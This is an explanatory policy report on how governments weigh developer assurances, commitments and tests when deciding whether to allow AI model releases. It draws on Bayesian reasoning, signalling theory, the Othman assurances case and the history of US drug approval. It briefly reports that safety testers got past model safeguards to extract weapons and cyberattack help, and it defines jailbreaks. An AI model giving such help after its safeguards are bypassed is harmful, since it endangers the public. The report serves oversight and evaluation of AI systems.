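# Assurances and evidence in government decisions to allow AI releases

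## What a government decides when it allows an AI release

Many products that can hurt people, such as medicines, airliners and pacemakers, need official permission before the public can use them. Officials seldom know a product as well as its maker does, so they rely mostly on what the maker provides, such as a signed form, a promise, a comparison with something already on sale, or test results. Sometimes they also run their own tests.

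AI models are a recent and unusual addition to the list. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on huge amounts of text and other data. Nobody can tell from the weights everything the model will do. In June 2026 the US government blocked two models made by the company Anthropic and then cleared them within three weeks, partly because of what the company had agreed to do in future. How far a government can safely rely on such assurances depends first on what the developer wants it to allow.

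### What counts as a release

A release lets people outside the company start using a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or API (an interface that lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. Officials mostly deal with three situations in this range.

The familiar form of release is public access, in which the model runs on the company's machines and anybody with an account can send it requests. The company can monitor those requests, refuse some of them and cut users off. Researchers call this arrangement "structured access", a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Shevlane.

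A company can also open the same service to selected partners only. Fortune (2026) reported that in late June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore access to its model Mythos 5 for a small group that included cyber defenders, but not for anyone else. The state may itself be one of the partners. Defense One (2026) wrote that "access" for the US National Security Agency could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or getting access for security testing. An agency that only uses the company's service may know little more about the model than any other large customer.

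A company that publishes a model's weights, by contrast, puts them online for anyone to copy and cannot shut the model off if it later regrets the release. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who run a model on their own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor, but also warns that a released model is not necessarily usable. It estimates that running Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B took at least $200,000 worth of chips, whereas small models derived from the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. A price of $200,000 would deter a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service.

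### What permission looks like

Permission comes in several forms, and they differ in what officials have actually put their names to.

A licence is the plainest form of government permission. The developer may not act until an official approves, and the approval is recorded. The US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement by letter on 12 June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic now needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to foreigners on its own staff.

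Lifting a ban has the same practical result as granting a licence, but it commits officials to less. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June controls, he posted text referring to an evaluation of "diversion risks", which Fox Business quoted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, that term means the risk of goods ending up with the wrong people. Evaluating that risk does not amount to a finding that the models are safe.

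With a cleared filing, the developer submits a document and officials accept it as sufficient, so they are largely judging the document. Many medical devices reach American patients this way. The maker files a comparison with an older device, and the Food and Drug Administration clears the new one.

A review can also end without objection, when officials have a set period to examine the model and the developer goes ahead once it expires. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary early look of up to 30 days and does not authorise compulsory licensing. That period can end without anyone in government having approved anything. The developer can still truthfully tell the public that the government examined its model before launch, and many people will take that as an endorsement.

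The European Union mostly does not require advance permission for general-purpose models. Its officials can still demand evaluations and restrict a model's access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported when those powers took effect in August 2026.

### Five kinds of claim

Suppose a company called Alder wants to release Heron, a model that is very good at finding security holes in software, to the public. Officials worry that criminals will use it to break into hospitals' systems. Alder has built safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering requests and answers. Before the launch, the officials receive five kinds of claims.

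- An attestation is a signed statement that something is true now, usually with a penalty if it is false. Alder's chief executive signs a letter stating that Heron's weights sit on servers that meet a named security standard and that no outsider has copied them.
- A commitment is a promise about future conduct, so it cannot be true or false on the day that someone makes it. Alder promises to tell the government within 48 hours whenever it learns of a serious new jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.
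- A comparison sets the product beside what people can already get. Alder argues that a free, downloadable model finds nearly as many security holes as Heron does, so that a criminal would gain little from Heron. The extra risk, if there is any, goes by the name of marginal risk.
- A developer's test is one that the developer runs, controls or pays for. Alder's engineers and a firm it has hired spend 300 hours trying to make Heron write a working attack. They succeed twice, Alder fixes both faults, and it sends the officials a report.
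- In a state's test, government staff examine the model themselves. They get Heron for three weeks before the launch and try their own attacks on it.

These claims are about different things. The signed letter concerns Alder's servers, and the promise concerns what Alder will do next year. The comparison is as much about the free model as about Heron, and only the tests involve trying to make Heron misbehave. All five claims could be true and the officials could still be wrong about the hospitals, for example if Alder retrained Heron in the week after the government's testers returned it.

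In practice, a government receives these kinds of claims together, and public accounts of its decision may focus on one kind. For example, DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick tied the lifting of the June controls to a list of things Anthropic had agreed to do. The items on that list are commitments, even if tests informed them.

### Two meanings of "assurance"

People often call claims like Alder's "assurances", and the word causes trouble because engineers and auditors use it for something else.

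Professionals use "assurance" to mean something a person arrives at by checking, rather than something a person gives, as in "the company assured the minister that the model was safe." The British government's Government Project Delivery *Glossary* defines it as confidence "derived from objective information", and adds that doubts about the integrity of the information reduce it. An industrial security standard, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon under *Assurance*, treats it as an attribute of a system that gives grounds for confidence that the system enforces its security policy. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Concepts and vocabulary* (2019), a vocabulary standard for software engineers, centres on stating claims and supporting them with argument and evidence. A revised edition, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), keeps "claim" and "evidence"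 as separate terms.

So "the government obtained assurance that Heron is safe" might mean that engineers spent months studying the question, or that someone from Alder called to say it was safe. From here on, we use "assurance" in its everyday sense, to mean a statement or promise that someone offers so that the state will accept a risk. We call the engineers' sense "safety assurance". Evidence, unlike either, is an observation that would be markedly less likely if the product were unsafe. An assurance may come with a lot of evidence or none.

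### Who the officials are, and what they can see

Four public bodies come up again and again.

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Later in 2026 it became the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
- The US National Security Agency (NSA) is the country's main signals intelligence and cyber organisation, and under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".
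- The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, and it tests leading models before and after their launch.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and it alone of the four can bring fines against a developer.

No government knows a new model as well as the company that built it, partly because officials cannot buy a copy to test if the company keeps the weights to itself. A car regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, which is roughly what the US highway safety agency does before publishing the results. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with AI testing, which relies on voluntary cooperation. Once a model is on sale, officials can open an account like anyone else, but that gives them only the finished service with its filters in place. American and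 British testers need the company's agreement to examine the model without its safeguards, to see records of how it behaved in training, or to test it before launch. The EU has had stronger powers on paper since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can now require documents and access to models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

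The developer also holds the test results. It knows which tests it ran, which ones it dropped and what the bad results looked like. An official who sees only the final report cannot tell whether good results came from thorough testing or luck. Outsiders know even less. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had finished its voluntary framework for testing these models in August 2026 and had still not published it by 10 September. By then Congress had begun asking why CAISI no longer made its reports public.

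Expertise is the third thing the companies have more of, and governments differ a good deal in how much they have. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and ABC News reported that it had no permanent head in November 2026. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its senior scientists include former team leads from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists, and "AI Safety" is one of its six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget too small for the enforcement it faces, and wanted at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

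A state can buy expertise, as Britain has done, but money alone does not give it access to a model that the owner keeps private. Even Britain's well-funded testing institute limits what it claims for its tests. In *Our First Year*, an account of the institute's beginnings, Ilott and Leung wrote that the tests are not "government safety certificates", that the institute never endorses a model's safety, and that the companies remain ultimately responsible.

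Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and test the model without permission. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, for example, after the Chinese company Z.ai put it online in June 2026. But after publication nobody can recall the model, even if the test results are bad.

### Two ways to be wrong

Officials who rule on Heron can err by allowing a model that turns out to be dangerous or by blocking one that would have done more good than harm.

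The first mistake mostly harms people who never agreed to the risk, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers have stopped working. People disagree about how likely such harm is, but safeguards do fail. The Star, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reported that the UK institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its staff had got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The staff were skilled and were deliberately trying to break the safeguards, so their success is evidence of what a determined expert could do, but weaker evidence of how often anyone does it.

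Blocking a release also harms people, including those who defend computer systems. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as its strongest cybersecurity model, which makes it useful to people who repair security holes as well as to people who exploit them. A block can also affect more people than the order covers. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Other companies then had to guess what might happen to them. Axios, in *AI+ Government* (2026), described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions with few published standards. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that suddenly removing America's best models from foreign users undercut the government's own programme for exporting American AI. Rep. Liccardo's office, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), pointed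 out that an action against one company raised questions for the whole industry.

A little arithmetic shows how the two mistakes pull against each other. Let *p* be the chance that Heron is dangerous, *D* the net cost of allowing it if it is, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it is not. Allowing Heron has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Allowing is the cheaper course when

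*p* < *B* / (*B* + *D*).

If a wrong approval would do 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, officials should allow Heron only when they put the chance of danger below 1 in 21 (just under 5 per cent). Suppose Alder wants to publish the weights, and *D* rises to 200 times *B* because nobody could withdraw the model if problems appeared. The limit then drops to about half of one per cent. Officials could therefore be right to allow one form of release and refuse another, even though the model and its test results are the same.

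There are no agreed figures for *D* or *B*, and officials do not calculate with this formula, but it shows the purpose of Alder's claims. Alder uses its letter, promise, comparison and test report to try to persuade officials that *p* is low or that *D* is smaller than they fear. Moving the limit makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely, whereas better information about Heron can make both less likely.

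Officials may give more weight to the harm from allowing a dangerous release than to the harm from blocking a useful one. An attack on a hospital has named victims and leads to an inquiry, while people who never had a useful product rarely know what they missed. Critics have long made the same complaint about drug regulators. The June block was an exception because people were already using the models and noticed at once.

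A block also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, keeping a model like Heron from the public delays the spread of its hacking ability by perhaps half a year. That delay is useful if defenders spend it finding and fixing the vulnerabilities that Heron would have found. They will do that faster if they have Heron, which is the main argument for giving a model to selected partners first.

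## How to tell evidence from reassurance

How far a claim about Heron should change officials' minds depends on how often the developer of a dangerous model would make the same claim. If that developer would make it as often as the developer of a safe model, officials learn nothing from it, even if the person making it is sincere.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is simplest with odds. A 90 per cent chance that Heron is safe means odds of 9 to 1, and a claim changes the odds like this:

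odds after the claim = odds before it × P(claim | safe) / P(claim | unsafe)

P(claim | safe) is the probability that officials would receive the claim if the model were safe, and P(claim | unsafe) is the probability that they would receive it if the model were unsafe. Statisticians call the first divided by the second the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the claim does not change the odds that the model is safe.

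Suppose the officials are 90 per cent sure that Heron is safe, and Alder's chief executive then writes to tell them that it is. (All the figures here are illustrative.) About 99 per cent of developers with a safe model would send such a letter, but so would 95 per cent of developers with an unsafe one, some because they want the sale and others because they don't know the model is unsafe. The letter is therefore about 1.04 times as likely (0.99 / 0.95) if Heron is safe as if it is unsafe. That raises the odds that Heron is safe from 9:1 to about 9.4:1, so the officials should now be 90.4 per cent sure.

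If Heron instead passes a test that 95 per cent of safe models pass, as do 20 per cent of unsafe ones, the ratio is 4.75. The odds rise to almost 43 to 1, and the officials should be 97.7 per cent sure that Heron is safe.

That difference can decide whether officials should allow Heron. When a wrong approval was 20 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the limit for allowing it was a chance of danger of just under 5 per cent. The chance is still 9.6 per cent after the letter, but 2.3 per cent after the test. Publishing the weights had a stricter limit of about half of one per cent, which one such test does not meet. A second test of the same quality would only just meet it, and only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two teams that work from the same list of attacks will tend to miss the same holes. This problem is extreme with letters. Twenty independent letters would bring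 the chance of danger below the limit for allowing Heron, but twenty letters from Alder are no more evidence than one.

The same rule applies to bad news. A failed test would cut the officials' confidence from 90 to 36 per cent. If Alder instead declined to send the letter, their confidence should fall from 90 to about 64 per cent, because only 1 per cent of safe developers would decline, compared with 5 per cent of unsafe ones. So a form that nearly every developer signs may still be worth demanding, because a refusal is some evidence that the developer is unsafe.

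Nobody has measured these percentages for AI developers. For any claim they receive, officials can still ask how hard it would have been for a company with a dangerous model to make the same claim.

### When words carry information

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. In the model, the sender reveals only the rough category their information falls into, and the report is more informative when their goals are more similar.

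*Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture by Wolitzky (2024), contains a simple version. Put Heron's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose the officials want the breadth of the release to match it. Alder always wants a release that is broader by 0.1. If the officials believed exact figures, Alder would add 0.1 to every figure, so exact figures cannot be credible. But Alder can credibly say whether Heron is above or below 0.3. Officials who hear "below" choose 0.15, the middle of that range, and officials who hear "above" choose 0.65. If Heron were at exactly 0.3, Alder would want 0.4, which is equally far from both. Alder prefers the narrower release if Heron is below 0.3 and the broader one if it is above, so it has no reason to lie. Once Alder's bias reaches 0.25, even this rough report is no longer credible.

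A licence is a worse case because officials can only say yes or no, and the applicant wants a yes whatever the truth is. Wolitzky gives this as an example of a situation in which talk is always uninformative. But a developer that expects a disaster to ruin it shares some of the officials' interests, which makes its assurances more credible. Officials can't easily see, though, how much the company fears a disaster compared with launching after its rivals.

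Even a sender with a fixed aim can sometimes say something useful. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller wants to sell one of two goods, does not mind which, and tells the buyer which is better. The buyer can believe this, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Alder could likewise credibly tell officials which of two models was safer if it needed approval for only one and did not mind which. More generally, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) showed in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that such a sender becomes more credible by blurring the information that favours it. Wolitzky doubts how robust these results are. If Alder stood to earn slightly more from one of the models, it would probably say that model was safer whether or not it was.

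An assurance can be more convincing when it is costly to give, but only if it costs more for people with something to hide. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows this with employers who cannot tell how good an applicant is. Good workers produce 2 and poor workers produce 1. Education adds nothing to what either group produces, but *y* units of it cost a poor worker *y* and a good worker only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A good worker who gets 1.5 units is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 available without studying. A poor worker would be left with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and so does not study. Employers can then tell the groups apart by their education. If studying cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers could not tell them apart.

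By this standard, much safety spending is a weak signal. Alder could afford a $50 million safety laboratory whether or not Heron was dangerous. A promise to compensate every hospital that criminals attack with Heron would be a stronger signal, since it would cost Alder little if Heron is safe and a great deal if it isn't. Grossman (1981) made a similar argument about cars in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers cannot judge how well a factory has built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of quality. Heron's case is harder because a hospital may never find out which model its attackers used.

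CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023. It counted as costly signals any statements or actions that would hurt the sender if it failed to make good on them. Its examples include public commitments to test models, big early investments in testing facilities, and verification that continues over time. An official could learn more about Heron from some of these than from others. Money that Alder has already spent on a testing facility shows that it can test, but not that it will act on the results, because the money is gone either way. Continuing verification is more informative because it keeps hurting a company that has something to hide.

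### What silence means

The situation is different if a developer cannot lie but can choose what to leave out. Grossman imagined a seller of boxes that each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may label a box, any label must be true, and buyers know that the seller has counted. A box marked "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, an unmarked box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best to state the full number. Milgrom (1981) likewise concluded in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers should assume anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

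Grossman's argument depends on conditions that AI developers mostly don't meet. If they did, officials would hardly need powers to demand documents, because they could treat every gap in Alder's file as bad news, and Alder would hurry to fill the gaps.

One is that anybody can open the box afterwards and count. Grossman contrasts checkable facts, such as a diamond's weight, with a doctor's boast of being the best in the world, which is too vague to check. "Heron is safe" is much more like the boast. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called for AI developers to make verifiable claims instead, precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. "In 300 hours, the testers got Heron to write two working attacks" would qualify, provided somebody outside Alder could see the testers' records.

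Buyers also have to know that the seller has counted the apples. Officials often don't know which tests a developer has run. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that some silent sellers have no information, and that sellers with bad news can hide among them. For example, suppose that every number of apples is equally likely and that half of the sellers have never counted. Buyers will then pay for about 41 apples when the box is unmarked, and every seller who knows the box holds fewer will keep quiet. A developer that expects bad news may even prefer not to run the test.

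Disclosure can also do harm. A full account of how testers broke Heron's safeguards would be useful to criminals and to Alder's competitors. In the model in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), a firm discloses only if its value, minus the cost of disclosing, is at least as high as the price it would get by staying silent. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 10 apples, and every number is again equally likely, sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent and buyers pay them for 10. Bertomeu and colleagues also showed that if very bad outcomes are common enough, buyers may think so poorly of silence that every firm discloses despite the cost.

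The best performers sometimes don't disclose their results. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research finding that the highest-rated restaurants do not disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly good ones do so to stand out from worse ones. A famous AI developer might also feel no need to prove itself.

People have to learn to be suspicious of silence. Big Think reported on an experiment in which senders with poor results gained by keeping quiet, because receivers guessed too generously what those results were. The experimenters concluded that buyers may not learn to interpret silence correctly unless they get fast and precise feedback about their mistakes. Somebody who buys the same cereal every week gets that feedback, but officials rule on a handful of frontier models a year, and the harm from a bad decision may take months to appear or may never be traceable to the model.

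Officials can avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions. If they ask Alder whether it ran a particular test and what the result was, Alder would have to lie to present a bad result as a lack of information.

### When lying pays

Cheap talk and facts that anyone can check are, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts it, two extremes of a continuum. Most of what companies tell governments is somewhere in between, because a lie might get them into trouble. A company that cares only about money will gain by making a false statement, or by breaking a promise, when

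*G* > *q* × *F*

where *G* is what it gains, *q* is the chance that somebody detects and proves the breach, and *F* is the total penalty, including lost business.

Suppose Alder knows that outsiders have copied Heron's weights. Admitting it would delay the launch and cost $60 million. If Alder lies, there is a 10 per cent chance that officials will find out and impose a $200 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20 million, so lying leaves Alder $40 million better off on average. To make honesty more profitable, the government would have to raise the penalty above $600 million or the chance of detection above 30 per cent. Improving detection is often more practical, because a company cannot pay a fine larger than everything it owns. A larger fine may also fail to deter executives who expect to have left, with their bonuses, before anyone finds out.

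A credible penalty makes statements more informative even if nobody is ever punished. In the earlier example, 95 per cent of developers with an unsafe model were willing to send the letter. If the threat of punishment cut that to 30 per cent, the letter would raise the officials' confidence from 90 to 96.7 per cent, nearly as much as the test would.

But punishment only discourages people who know they are lying. Suppose half of the developers with unsafe models sincerely believe their models are safe, and sign as readily as anyone else. Then about 65 per cent of all developers with unsafe models will still sign, and the letter raises confidence only to 93.2 per cent. This seriously limits the value of signed statements about how an AI model will behave, because even its developer cannot fully predict that. The problem is much smaller for statements about things the company does know, such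 as who has access to its servers.

### A court's test for promises

Promises are harder to judge because there is nothing to check yet. Courts have faced this problem when a government wants to deport someone to a country that practises torture, and that country promises to treat the person well, which lawyers call a diplomatic assurance.

The European Court of Human Rights set out a detailed test for assurances in January 2012, in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom*. Britain wanted to deport Omar Othman to Jordan, where a UN committee had described torture as "widespread and routine". Jordan had signed a memorandum promising to treat him properly, and a Jordanian organisation, the Adaleh Centre, was to visit him in detention. The judges held that assurances are not sufficient in themselves and that a court must examine whether they would protect the person in practice. Paragraph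 189 of the judgment lists eleven factors for courts to consider. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for a promise by Alder.

| The Court's factor | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| 1. Whether the Court has seen the terms | Whether officials, and preferably the public, can read the promise |
| 2. Whether the terms are specific or vague | "Within 48 hours" or "promptly" |
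| 3. Who gave the assurance, and whether that person can bind the state | Whether the signatory can bind the company |
| 4. Whether local authorities will abide by a central government's word | Whether product teams and business partners will follow it |
| 5. Whether the treatment is legal or illegal in the receiving state | Whether the law already forbids the conduct |
| 6. Whether the state is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights | Whether the company is within reach of the country's courts |
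| 7. The strength of relations between the states, including the record on similar assurances | Past dealings, including earlier promises |
| 8. Whether monitors can objectively verify compliance | Access to logs, staff and the model |
| 9. Whether the state has an effective system against torture, and investigates and punishes it | Whether the company investigates its own failures and lets outsiders in |
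| 10. Whether the person has suffered ill-treatment there before | Whether earlier models caused the same harm |
| 11. Whether domestic courts have examined the assurance | Whether an independent body has examined the promise |

Jordan did badly on several of these, and both sides accepted that Othman would be at real risk without the assurances. The judges still found the assurances sufficient on torture. The memorandum was more detailed and formal than any they had seen before, and it had the support of the King and of senior officials in the intelligence service whose officers would hold Othman. A British tribunal had also heard expert witnesses cross-examined about it. The judges admitted the Adaleh Centre had no direct experience of monitoring, but they thought its visits would matter and that Jordan had a strong incentive to keep its word to Britain in such a prominent case.

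Othman won his case because the assurances dealt adequately with one danger but left another in place. The European Court of Human Rights (2012) explained in its press release that Britain could not deport him while there was a real risk that a Jordanian court would use evidence against him that had been obtained by torture. Officials reading a developer's promises could easily overlook a similar gap, for example by treating a good promise to report jailbreaks as if it were a promise to prevent them.

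Human rights organisations had told the Court that such assurances do not work. They said that torturers work in secret, victims are afraid to talk, and neither government wants to discover a breach, since it would show that the receiving state had broken its word and make it harder for the sending state to deport the next person. The last objection also applies to AI. Officials who have publicly cleared a model will be embarrassed if its developer has broken the conditions, so they are poorly placed to look for breaches. Checks can also come too late. In an earlier case, Sweden's ambassador and staff first visited a man five weeks after his return to Egypt, and the UN Human Rights Committee criticised them for missing the period of greatest danger. For a new model, that period could well be the first few weeks after launch, when many people are trying to break its safeguards.

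The judgment also cites *Suresh*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada thought a promise not to execute someone generally more reliable than a promise not to torture them, because it is easier to monitor and because a government may be unable to control its own police. The court advised ministers to consider whether a state had the capacity to keep its word, and the same question applies to AI companies. Alder can report a jailbreak within 48 hours of learning about it, but it cannot ensure that nobody ever jailbreaks Heron, so promising that would be worth little even from an honest company.

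Other parts of the test transfer less well. The Court was asking whether one man faced a real risk of torture, and the ban on torture is absolute, so the judges could not weigh that risk against the benefits of deporting him. Officials deciding whether to allow a model's release must weigh harms and benefits to millions of people they cannot identify. Under the fifth factor, the Court is more sceptical of a promise to refrain from something that is already illegal, since a state that tortures is already ignoring its own law. A company's promise to obey the law, by contrast, may be reliable, but it usually adds nothing to the law. Promises by companies are also easier to enforce. Britain could not fine Jordan for breaking its promise, but a government can attach legal penalties to a promise by a company within its jurisdiction.

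### How a reputation counts

One could object that this is too suspicious, since people often rightly rely on each other's word and a company's reputation is information too. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long regarded reputations and brand names as private ways to give firms a reason to keep their contracts when no outsider can enforce them. Spence, too, saw costly signals as a substitute for reputation, which job seekers are in the market too rarely to build.

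The objection is correct, and the formula can account for it. If Alder's earlier models have mostly turned out to be safe, officials can reasonably start with higher odds that Heron is safe too. Alder's honesty affects a separate term, P(claim | unsafe), the chance that it would call a dangerous model safe. To estimate that chance, officials need to look at what Alder said when it had bad news. They can't estimate it from thirty safe models that Alder correctly described as safe, because a company that called every model safe would have the same record.

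Suppose instead that three of Alder's earlier models had serious faults, and that each time Alder told the officials before anyone else noticed. Three cases are too few to conclude that Alder would never call an unsafe model safe. Laplace's rule, a correction for small samples, adds one imaginary case in which Alder reported the fault and one in which it didn't, which gives a one in five chance that Alder would call an unsafe model safe. Its letter about Heron would then raise the officials' confidence from 90 to 97.8 per cent, about as much as the test did.

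Few companies have a record like that, and a good record can mislead. The three confessions may have done Alder very little harm, but the launch of Heron could decide whether the company survives. In the deterrence condition, the value of Alder's reputation is part of *F*, and a large enough *G* will still outweigh it. The people who made the confessions may also have left the company.

Researchers have started to assemble records of this kind, for example in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking beyond explicit commitments to what organisations reveal through their ordinary business. For Alder, that might include how quickly it has fixed faults that outsiders reported, and whether it has ever delayed a launch because of a bad test result.

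## Who has to prove what before a release

Officials can weigh only the claims and test results they receive, and often they receive too few. A test may be inconclusive, the file may have gaps, or officials may run out of time to read it. A rule written long beforehand then usually determines whether Heron is released to the public.

That rule, the burden of proof, sets who must show what, and what happens if nobody shows anything. In law, the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be, and likelihood ratios can put a number on it. If officials start with odds of 9 to 1 that Heron is safe, and a wrong approval would do 20 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, they need odds of 20 to 1 to approve it. Alder therefore has to supply evidence at least 2.2 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If Alder wants to publish the weights, and a wrong approval would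 do 200 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the evidence has to be at least 22 times as likely.

The default outcome matters as much as the standard. If Alder needs approval to launch, too little evidence hurts Alder. But if Alder may launch unless officials object by a deadline, the lack of evidence hurts the public instead, and Alder benefits from anything that keeps the officials busy. The default also affects how much anyone learns, because a company has little reason to pay for a test if it would get the same decision without one.

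| Regime | Who must show what | If officials never answer |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines under the 1938 law | The maker files safety tests, and officials must find fault with them | The maker may sell the drug |
| US medicines since 1962 | The maker shows that the drug is safe and that it works | The maker may not sell the drug |
| US AI models under Executive Order 14409, as written | The developer may offer its model for testing, but nobody has to show that it is safe | The developer may release the model |
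| Public generative AI services in China | The developer shows that the service meets set pass marks, and officials test it too | The developer may not launch the service |

### How American drug law changed its default

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test the product before selling it.

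Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required the maker of a new drug to file an application with reports of the tests it had run to show that the drug was safe. The maker did not have to show that the drug worked. Unless officials refused the application or extended the deadline, it took effect on the sixtieth day and the drug was allowed. They could extend the deadline to at most 180 days in all, and if they had not refused the application by then, it also took effect.

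Thalidomide showed how fragile this arrangement was. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was poor, but the drug could go on sale if she did not act within 60 days. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and kept doing so until doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in late 1961. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Americans escaped most of the harm because one official had the persistence and time to keep objecting.

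The United States did not escape all of the harm from thalidomide, because a company could supply an unapproved drug to doctors for "investigation". Merrell had sent thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to roughly 20,000 patients. Giving an AI model to selected partners before its launch could have the same weakness if there were enough partners.

Under the amendments that Congress passed in October 1962, the FDA had 180 days to rule on an application, but a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency was late. The maker also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The law defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, so testimonials from doctors were not enough.

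### The review of drugs already on sale

Between 1938 and 1962, the FDA let thousands of drugs onto the market without asking whether they worked. In 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine them, and the programme that acted on the findings became known as the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation.

The Academy set up 30 panels of experts, each responsible for certain kinds of drugs. Makers submitted evidence for every use claimed on a drug's label. The panels weighed this evidence with published research, the FDA's files and their own clinical experience, then rated each claim on a scale from "effective" through "probably" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". When a claim fell short, the FDA gave the maker a period to produce proper trials or lose permission to make the claim.

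The panels reviewed about 4,000 drugs and more than 16,000 claims. According to the US Supreme Court's 1973 summary of the results, 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and only 434 of the drugs were effective for everything on their labels. The results improved after makers had a chance to run trials and drop weak claims. By 1984 the FDA had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051 as not effective, with 167 still undecided. About 31 per cent had therefore failed, even though their makers had had years to find evidence and a strong incentive to look for it.

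The panels ran no trials of their own and relied partly on judgement, so a failure meant that the maker had not shown that the drug worked, not necessarily that anyone had shown it to be ineffective. Even so, doctors had been prescribing these drugs with confidence based on their own experience and the makers' assurances, which were evidently poor guides to whether a drug had been shown to work.

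The review also showed how hard it is to change the default for something people already use. A drug already on sale stayed there until officials had justified removing it. The drug company Upjohn fought in court to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, after a panel recommended its withdrawal, and it stayed on sale until 1970. In the 1973 cases, the Supreme Court let the FDA refuse a full hearing to any maker that could not point to proper trials. Without those rulings, the agency might have had to hold a hearing for each disputed product.

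### What stricter proof cost

Stricter proof takes time, and patients who need a good drug suffer while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case against the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). New drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year after. Even after counting the benefits of keeping useless drugs off the market, Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

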